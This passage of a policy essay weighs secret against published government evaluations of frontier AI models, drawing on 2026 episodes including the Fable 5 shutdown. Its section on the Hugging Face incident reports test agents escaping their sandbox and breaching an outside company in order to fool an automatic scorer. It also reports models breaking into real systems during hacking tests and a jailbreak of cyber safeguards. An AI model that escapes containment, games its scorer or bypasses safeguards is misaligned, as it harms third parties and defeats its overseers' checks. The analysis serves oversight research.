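A broad coalition that included none of these three did agree on a letter to Trump, dated September 9. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and 28 groups signed, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" and accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security.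 They didn't specify which portions, which probably made it easier for so many groups to sign.

### The argument from trust

Cato's response to the unpublished framework contains the clearest version of an argument that all these groups use in some form. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An evaluation should give people a good reason to trust a model, or a good reason not to.
2. For that, people other than the evaluator have to be able to examine the grounds.
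3. A hidden test offers no grounds that they can examine.
4. A secret approval therefore reassures only those who already trust the approver.

Cato describes the evaluator as a "second voice" that checks a laboratory's own claims about safety. Suppose a hospital buys an approved model, and the model starts giving dangerous advice. If the hospital knows only that the model was approved, it can't tell whether it set the model up badly, the evaluator missed a flaw, or nobody could have foreseen the problem.

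But an evaluation can reduce harm as well as justify trust, and a secret one can do so even if it reassures nobody. If the NSA secretly finds that a model will help strangers attack power stations, and the developer fixes this before release, everyone is safer, including people who never hear about the test. Cato's further claim that a framework this opaque is "worse than no framework at all" therefore seems wrong.

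But a secret test reduces harm only if the test is good and someone acts on the result. Even then, the fix may cover only one developer's model while the same weakness remains in a rival's. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the programme is working. After a year without a disaster, an excellent secret test and a useless one would have much the same public record, so most members of Congress would have little basis for deciding whether to expand the programme or close it.

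Requiring that other people can examine the grounds is also too strong if it means everyone, but the evidence does have to be open to somebody competent who has no stake in the answer. Most patients have never read a drug trial. They rely on doctors, independent scientists and rival companies, who could have read the evidence and objected. In principle, the person who examines the evidence could have a security clearance.

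People can also trust a method they don't understand if it has a good track record. They can judge a weather forecaster without seeing the equations, by comparing the forecasts with the weather. A classified AI test is hard to judge this way. The public may learn of approved models that later caused harm, but it rarely learns of models that officials blocked, and it can't tell which of those would have been harmless.

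Even a hidden test gives outsiders some grounds for confidence in a model that passes. Suppose 20 of every 100 models sent for review are dangerous. A good test catches 18 of them and passes all 80 safe models, so 2 of the 82 approved models are dangerous, or about 2%. A lax test also passes all the safe models but catches only 2 dangerous ones, so 18 of the 98 approved models are dangerous, or about 18%. Someone who knows only that a model passed, and thinks the two tests equally likely, should estimate the risk at about 11%, compared with 20% before the review.

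A secret approval can partly reassure an undecided person, but Cato argues convincingly that how much it does so depends almost entirely on what that person already believed about the tester. The Center for American Progress, for example, links the secrecy to what it calls Trump's "history of corruption and retaliation against enemies". A reader who believes that approvals follow political favour would learn nothing from one. Cato points out that restrictions can raise suspicion too. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, people could wonder whether it was reacting to a danger or to a company it disliked. Published reasons wouldn't persuade every sceptic, but they would give sceptics something to judge besides the president's character.

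### Whether the government has much to hide

A commentary in Semafor accepts much of this. Regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for car safety, and a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence. The comparison with cars is imperfect, since a published crash test doesn't teach anyone how to cause a crash. But the commentary argues that people shouldn't worry that officials are hiding something important, because there "isn't a ball to hide yet". Private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does, and nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming, and it would want to keep any knowledge about hacking private anyway.

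The government's methods may well be immature, given CAISI's small budget and the lack of new money for the NSA's benchmark. If they are, officials have less to protect and more to gain from outside criticism. Customers would also benefit from knowing that a review was basic, because they would rely on it less.

Semafor compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to become safe. But aviation is a rather good example in favour of public evaluation, because investigators usually publish their findings after a crash so that every airline can learn from it. The point about a head start is stronger, because it explains why officials might want to keep quiet about what a new model can do. It doesn't explain why they would need to hide how they choose the partners who get it early.

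### Learning from the Hugging Face incident

Protect Democracy's main example of useful publication is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI found this out on July 20 and announced it the next day.

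Two long reports followed on August 26, about six weeks after the break-in. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages, and an independent one by METR and the research group Redwood Research ran to 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

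METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation that three researchers carried out at OpenAI's offices on six days over two and a half weeks. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out in a private draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set, and they ended up with about 1,300. Each transcript recorded the actions and written reasoning of one agent (one running copy of a model working on its own task). The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another without permission. About 1,200 agents had taken part in these exchanges, and some 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

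After investigating, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to their test and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected a common belief that the agents had broken in to steal the answers. A laboratory that relied on that belief might have worked on hiding the answers and missed the more important problem of agents trying to fool the scorer.

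Other developers could also use what OpenAI disclosed about its own failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Another company can check its own tests for impossible tasks and teach its models to stop when they encounter one. OpenAI also found that it had not been monitoring its models' reasoning during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. Staff had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who later handled a related security incident didn't realise how serious it was.

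The best evidence that others learned something comes from Anthropic, which responded to OpenAI's July 21 announcement well before the long reports came out. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, across six of those runs, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on July 30 and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

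The review also led Anthropic to pause outside hacking tests of unreleased models and to add clearer limits in the instructions, checks that a sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene in real time. The company writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

OpenAI could have warned Anthropic privately, and that would probably have worked, since any sensible list of recipients would include Anthropic. A private warning would have done less for university groups, small developers and companies that build test environments, some of which OpenAI may not know exist. A public notice reaches them all and lets customers ask their suppliers whether they have checked. But Anthropic acted on a short announcement, so its response is stronger evidence for prompt disclosure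 than for a 91-page report.

METR's report wasn't completely independent. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove anything that wasn't already public. It also limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that a fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

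Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied. Because METR published these weaknesses, readers can discount the findings accordingly. If a classified report relied on the same kind of analysis, only readers with clearance could do that.

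Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions given to the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own account of July 29. By the time OpenAI reported the incident, its victim had already gone public. When a model does something alarming inside a sealed test, there is no outside victim to force the developer to disclose it, so this case provides little evidence of how often such results stay private.

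Protect Democracy also argues that people now trying to prevent another break-in like this one don't know whether the federal review tests for it. The June order's classified benchmark covers only hacking ability. The framework might also cover behaviour, but only people who have read it can know. Pressure to publish the framework grew after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

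### What surveys show about trust

Most Americans support publication. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, about a week after the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In it, 89% supported making companies disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent review before those systems went into use. Asked whom they trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% didn't feel familiar enough with the situation to answer.

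Other surveys suggest that people would prefer independent experts to either the government or the companies. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the companies themselves to do it (respondents could evidently choose more than one). Fathom (2025) found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI and 35% trusted the federal government. These results support investigations like METR's more than they support a company's own system card or an NSA benchmark. But they don't show that people reject secret testing, because people can want independent testers without minding whether the testers publish everything.

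None of these surveys measured whether publishing evaluation results makes people trust a model or its evaluator more. A researcher could find out by telling one randomly chosen group only that a model had passed a government test, showing another group the results as well, and comparing how much each group trusts the model and the evaluator. Publication might do little to increase trust. In a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that government transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust.

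A negative effect wouldn't refute Cato's argument, which is about whether people have good reasons for their trust, not how much they trust. Publication ought to reduce trust if a test was careless or its result was alarming. Someone who read both reports of August 26 would reasonably trust OpenAI's test environments less.

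## The case for publishing some parts and classifying others

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants everything secret or everything public. The 28 groups that wrote to Trump in September accepted that officials might withhold portions of the framework, and the NSA published its advice on encryption in December without publishing its reasons. Under the middle position, officials would have to justify secrecy for each fact, and one secret fact would not make the whole evaluation secret. American policy already formally takes this approach. A 2009 White House order requires officials who classify a document to show which portions are classified and which are not.

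### Taking an evaluation apart

An evaluation that leads to a release decision has roughly eight parts: the legal authority for it, the rule on which models it covers, the method, the test items, the raw outputs, the score, the conclusion and the decision.

Publishing the legal authority for evaluations risks almost nothing, since an attacker would learn only what each agency may ask for. If that authority stays secret, a developer can't tell whether it must comply with an agency's request.

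Whether to publish the *coverage rule* is a harder question. A foreign agency could learn from a detailed threshold which hacking abilities worry American officials, and a developer might try to keep its model just below it. But a developer that doesn't know the rule can't tell whether to plan for a review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a compromise in which officials keep their benchmarks classified but publish a screen based on computing power or broad abilities. Export controls on hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. A computing screen would be crude because it would miss a small model that hacks unusually well, so officials would also need some way to select other models for review.

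A general description of the evaluation method is fairly safe to publish, and nobody can interpret the score without it. Special techniques for drawing out a model's abilities are riskier to publish because attackers can use them too.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test items, especially any built on an unrepaired software flaw. Gray Swan, a company that tests models, keeps its items private but publishes its methods and every result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that an attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can compare the two models without seeing the prompts, but they have to trust that the prompts were good because they can't check them.

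*Raw outputs* include transcripts of successful attacks, which are often the most dangerous material in an evaluation. Raw outputs are also the best evidence of why a model did something, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed. The *score* is much safer to publish, and two governments have already published one for Kimi K3. A breakdown by task is riskier than a single score because an attacker could use it to learn which kinds of system the model is good at breaking into. Even a single score may help a thief decide which model to steal.

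Secrecy does the most harm when it covers an evaluation's conclusion and the release decision. Hospitals and power companies need to know about a danger to prepare for it, and a developer can't contest a decision without seeing the reasons for it. The main risk of publishing them is that an alarming conclusion draws attackers' interest before defences are in place. This risk usually justifies delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy.

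Suppose the NSA tests Heron, the invented model whose developer sent it to the agency before selling it, on 60 simulated break-ins. Twelve of them depend on real flaws that no vendor has fixed. Heron completes 33 break-ins, including 4 of those 12. Officials ask the developer to release the model only to trusted partners for 60 days.

| Part | Heron's evaluation | Published at once | Kept back, and until when |
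|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Section 3 of the June order and a written request to the developer | Everything | Nothing |
| Coverage rule | A public computing screen, then a threshold of 50% on the NSA's test | The screen | The threshold, while the test is in use |
| Method | Five attempts per task, common hacking tools, safeguards off | These settings | Special techniques for drawing out abilities |
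| Test items | 60 simulated break-ins | Two tasks from an older version of the test | 48 tasks until the NSA replaces them; 12 at least until vendors repair the flaws |
| Raw outputs | 300 transcripts | A few harmless excerpts | The rest, which cleared outsiders may read |
| Score | 33 of 60, or 55% | The total | Results by task, including the 4 of 12 |
| Conclusion | Heron could help a moderately skilled criminal break into a regional power company | The conclusion and its main uncertainties | The equipment at risk, until its owners have protected it |
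| Decision | Trusted partners only for 60 days | The decision, outline reasons and end date | The partners' security arrangements |

Even with this division, published scores can reveal a secret threshold. Anyone who knows that Heron is covered at 55% can infer that the threshold is no higher than that. If officials then announce that a rival model scored 47% and isn't covered, the threshold must lie between the two figures, and results for a few more models would be enough to determine it. Officials who publish scores might as well publish the threshold. That seems tolerable as long as the test items stay secret, because a developer can't easily aim for 49% on a test it has never seen.

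Readers can infer more damaging information from a partial disclosure, as cryptographers did from the NSA's December advice. Someone therefore has to read all the parts intended for publication together, alongside older publications, before they are released.

### Sorting results by audience

The most detailed scheme for reporting results comes from industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information from biological tests into three tiers, based on expert discussions and the early thinking of the Forum's member companies.

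The public tier includes the research question, the general design, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. Reports on benchmarks should also give one example question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. The next tier, for trusted networks of government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors, adds detailed methods, a fuller interpretation of the results, and complete "threat models", which describe how a particular misuse could unfold. The private tier holds training data, private datasets and specific exploitable weaknesses. Only those who need this material to act on the risk, such as the developer, the evaluator or a security agency, would see it.

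Information about a weakness can go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it or a set period has passed. The Forum gives 12 months as an example, which suits AI much better than the ten-year default for classified documents.

Eight of the 18 kinds of information can change tier depending on the result. An evaluator would normally name the model it tested, for instance, but not if the report would point readers to an unreleased model with an exploitable weakness. Some experts want evaluators to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a record of the model failing is fairly harmless and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, an evaluator may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

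Withholding details about dangerous models makes sense as a precaution, but the public would then get the most evidence about harmless models and the least about the models that someone might want to halt. Regular readers of evaluation reports would also notice when a developer left out the usual details, and could guess why.

The experts disagreed about "model enhancements", the extra tools or training that testers use to bring out a model's full abilities. Many wanted to publish them, but too few agreed, so the Forum put them in the tier for trusted networks. That leaves the public unsure how much a low score means. The Forum suggests publishing a rough measure of effort instead, such as the hours spent.

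The Forum has since applied a similar idea to jailbreaks, proposing a severity rating modelled on the scores that security teams use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The rating would reflect how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A developer could publish the rating without publishing the jailbreak.

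### How much outside evaluators should see

Reporting rules are of limited use if the evaluator never got a proper look at the model. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

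- **AL1** is "black-box" access with minimal information. The evaluator sends requests and reads the replies, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2** is "grey-box" access with substantial information. The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. It might suit a model that is considerably more capable than the last one.
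- **AL3** is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine the model's internal signals in full and retrain it. It might suit a very large jump in ability, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. The levels for time range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 include about 21 business days, so a developer that granted the full period would barely reach the top level.

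Deeper access mostly reduces the chance that testers miss a dangerous ability, but it also creates new ways to leak information. An evaluator can use next-word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Someone with a version that never refuses could use it for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators study the model's internals through a controlled interface, without getting a copy of the weights. They also suggest precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms.

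Hurel and colleagues approach the same problem from the security side. Their matrix gives a rough severity rating to each combination of six types of access and seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen logins, and access that continues after it should have ended. They list precautions for each risk and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. An evaluator who can only send requests can't copy the weights, but a login that still works after the contract ends is a problem at any level of access.

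The ratings are informed judgements from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier laboratories, rather than measured rates of leaks. Google supported the project. The matrix leaves out testing by government regulators and law enforcement, so it would need adapting before anyone applied it to a cleared evaluator working for the NSA. It is more immediately useful in negotiation, where a developer that refuses access on security grounds would have to name the risk, and the evaluator could offer a precaution against it.

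### Assessors for the government's own tests

The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing outside assessors into the classified process. Under its plan, written by Mingyan Liu, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards the NSA uses for frontier models. The government funds these centres for long-term technical work but does not run them directly. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

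The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme under which outside assessors check cloud services before the government uses them. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Companies could then find out how to qualify for early access even if the assessments were secret.

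An evaluation centre can be independent of developers and still depend on the government. The NSA sponsors the IDA centre, which would find it difficult to tell its sponsor that the benchmark was bad. A centre with a different sponsor might find that easier. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a Commerce Department centre that could compete with industry for staff and work on evaluating models.

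*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, goes further and calls for NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety levels are a good example of partial secrecy, since anyone can read what the highest level requires without learning what a particular laboratory stores.

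Teams of federal examiners would also work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to buildings and models, and would check safeguards while a model was still in development. The proposal limits their authority to national security, which excludes content moderation and business decisions. California may try something similar. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the state's November proposals include independent monitors for AI laboratories.

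The unsigned proposal contains no rule on whether the examiners' findings would become public, and its two precedents, bank examination and nuclear inspection, differ on disclosure. Banks generally may not disclose what federal examiners conclude about them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its resident inspectors' safety reports but withholds the details of security inspections, which is much closer to the middle position of publishing some parts and classifying others.

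### The Skipjack review

In 1993, the US government tried having outside experts with security clearances review Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified as Secret. The Clipper chip used Skipjack and was meant as a drop-in replacement for chips that used DES, according to the cryptographer Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The chip also had a deliberate back door. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a "law enforcement access field", which investigators with legal authority could use to recover the key to that conversation.

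Many people distrusted a secret cipher from an intelligence agency, so NIST invited 11 experts to examine it. They had to get security clearances and report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES.

Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by a shortcut. They estimated that it would be 36 years before trying every key cost as little as it then did for DES, because Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer and they assumed that computing costs would halve every 18 months. They also concluded that the cipher would remain strong even if an attacker knew its design.

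Skipjack's designer explained every feature to the reviewers, who also ran their own statistical tests and checked whether it was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. But they reported only 37 days after their first meeting. They wrote that they couldn't match the scale of the NSA's own evaluation, so they concentrated on reviewing how the agency had done it. NSA staff helped them program and run the tests on an NSA computer. Maher was also working on the AT&T telephone device that used the chip. The first meeting took place at an IDA research centre, and Liu now suggests IDA as an assessor.

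The verdict on the cipher has held up, and nobody has found a practical shortcut against it. Still, outsiders learned more about its margin of safety in a week than the public had learned in the previous five years. The government published Skipjack in June 1998, and on July 2 Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported their first week of analysis in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. They had broken a variant that lacked three of the cipher's 320 XORs (simple operations that combine bits), using 512 chosen messages and about a million steps.

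*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described an embarrassing flaw in the back door, based on experiments with a prototype card called Tessera, which used the same system for computer data. The 128-bit access field included a 16-bit checksum, a short code that the receiving device used to check that the field was genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so someone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could try random fields on their own card until one passed, then send it with a message. The recipient's device would accept the message, but investigators would recover a useless key. Blaze estimated that the search would take about 42 minutes on average.

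The 42-minute delay would ruin a telephone call but not an email. AT&T also noted that a Tessera user could access the field, while a Clipper telephone user could not. NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had met its "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications that police could still tap with lawful authority. That assessment was rather generous, because the people police most wanted to tap had the strongest reason to accept the delay.

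Blaze's finding was consistent with the reviewers' conclusions. They had vouched for the cipher and written that message security depended on the whole system. NSA staff had briefed them on the access field, but they left the wider system for a final report because parts of it were still being designed. No final report seems to have appeared. The reviewers had also accepted that Skipjack should stay secret, partly because anyone who knew the design could build a compatible device without a working access field, but Blaze got much the same result without knowing the design.

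A cleared panel could similarly check whether the NSA's hacking benchmark uses realistic tasks, whether the scoring is right and whether the conclusion follows from the results. It could not vouch for safeguards or behaviour that it hadn't examined. Whatever the panel concludes about the benchmark, outside researchers will need access to the models themselves, just as Blaze needed a card rather than a clearance.

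### Objections and replies

An agency that clears reviewers can also choose agreeable ones, limit what they see and object to what they write. The Skipjack panel's report reads as a sincere judgement, and it was right about the cipher, but more than half of the people NIST invited never took part. Liu answers that federally funded centres have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. That addresses pressure from developers, but only partly addresses pressure from their sponsor. Even so, a second group of experts might catch an error in a system where the NSA's director both sets the threshold and applies it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

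Public summaries can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. A newspaper reader in 1993 could easily have taken "Skipjack is strong" to mean "Clipper is sound", although the reviewers had warned that the cipher was only one component. The Frontier Model Forum would have evaluators publish the limitations of their tests and, for tests that involve people, how well the participants did. A summary of Heron's result should state on its first page that the NSA tested only hacking. It might also state who wrote it, because a panel that did the work is less likely to overstate the result than a press office.

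Extra review takes time, which is scarce when a developer is waiting to launch. The Skipjack panel examined only one component, and its review would have overrun the order's 30-day limit by a week. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. Charnock and colleagues suggest having a single contact at the company to coordinate the work, and using standard terms so that companies and evaluators don't negotiate each test from scratch.

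Resident examiners could save more time than either measure, because they would know the model well before its launch. But they might come to see things the company's way. To guard against the same risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits an inspector's time at one plant to seven years, which in AI would cover several generations of models.

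## Releases halted or delayed by the US government in 2026

In June 2026, before its review framework existed, the US government restricted two companies' newest models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers that officials had approved. Reporters have reconstructed both episodes mostly from unnamed officials and company sources who often contradict one another.

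### The quarrel before the launch

Anthropic and the administration were already at odds over Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was sharing with selected organisations through its Glasswing programme. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post account that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

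If that is right, part of the government wanted controls before anyone had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The Post's story makes Amazon's part in the shutdown look smaller, so it should be read with some caution. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), citing the White House, also reports that officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecoms company a couple of weeks earlier.

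The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic says the government then explicitly approved the launch. Two days before that claim, a source close to the company had said only that officials knew the launch date and did not object.

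### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Amazon had told Anthropic. It isn't clear why the researchers were looking for one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

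Senior officials learned of the finding on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

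Officials say they spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline everywhere.

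The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, but it did not order a shutdown. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night to say that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Defense One (2026) reported that some NSA analysts were also about to lose access to Mythos.

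Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the export rules fit the case poorly. One rule the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that a customer who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received the model's technology. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, so the public could examine the government's legal grounds within four days, but not its technical grounds.

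### What the NSA is reported to have checked

Some accounts of the shutdown state as fact that the NSA confirmed Amazon's findings. The claim appears to come from one unnamed senior White House official in a June 13 Politico report. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, repeats the claims that the NSA verified the findings and that officials regarded this as "proof". Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises the same Politico report and mentions the "proof" but not the NSA.

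The NSA had roughly a day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter. That was long enough to repeat Amazon's prompts and see that they worked, which Anthropic never seriously disputed. It was harder to determine whether the prompts gave an attacker anything new. Testers would have to give the same tasks to other models, and the reports of the NSA's check do not mention such a comparison.

Officials later credited the evaluation to a different agency. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's function, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. Perhaps both the NSA and CAISI tested the model that Friday. A US official told Axios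 only that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed", which could mean before or after the letter.

An earlier secret test may have mattered more. According to TechSpot, The Economist reported that Senator Mark Warner had recounted a statement by the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, that Mythos had reportedly broken into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". This account is third-hand, and it concerns Mythos's capabilities rather than the strength of Fable 5's safeguards. But an official who had heard it would understandably treat even a small weakness in those safeguards as an emergency.

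### Two accounts of the same finding

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about almost everything except that the bypass existed:

| Disputed point | Anthropic and its sources | Officials and their sources |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | The government approved it | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and failed to "honor" the June order |
| The bypass | It was narrow and revealed a few minor flaws that other public models also find | It gave access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security |
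| The evidence | Officials described it verbally, and the letter gave no specifics | A trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and officials had "proof" |
| The response | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model |
| China | The White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos | Officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access |

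The fourth official claim has a named source, the presidential adviser David Sacks. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* describes his post. Semafor reported the claim about China in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, but could not establish which organisation was involved or how the White House knew. The organisation may have been the same South Korean company.

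Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence concerns the lack of a written explanation of why the government considered the jailbreak dangerous, and therefore of what would count as a repair. The company already knew the technique quite well. Amazon had told it about the jailbreak, and by the evening of June 12 it had seen a demonstration and read a report that it took to be the basis for the directive. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

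Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic on how much the bypass mattered. During the suspension, the company gave the same work to other models. According to Anthropic, several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

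Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it also let an outsider look. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with it. Nearly 80 security executives and experts then signed an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". (Their letter is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, since signing it did not require having read the report.)

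Officials could fairly reply that Amazon's report showed what some researchers got out of the model in a couple of days, not the most an attacker could get. Anthropic's classifiers were supposed to block the researchers' requests and didn't. Anthropic answers that it blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By this account, the bypass only let through requests within that margin. Pushing the technique as far as it would go would settle whether that is right. CAISI and the NSA could have done this, but the public has not seen what they found.

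### Eighteen days of negotiation

The halt took about a day. Undoing it took much longer:

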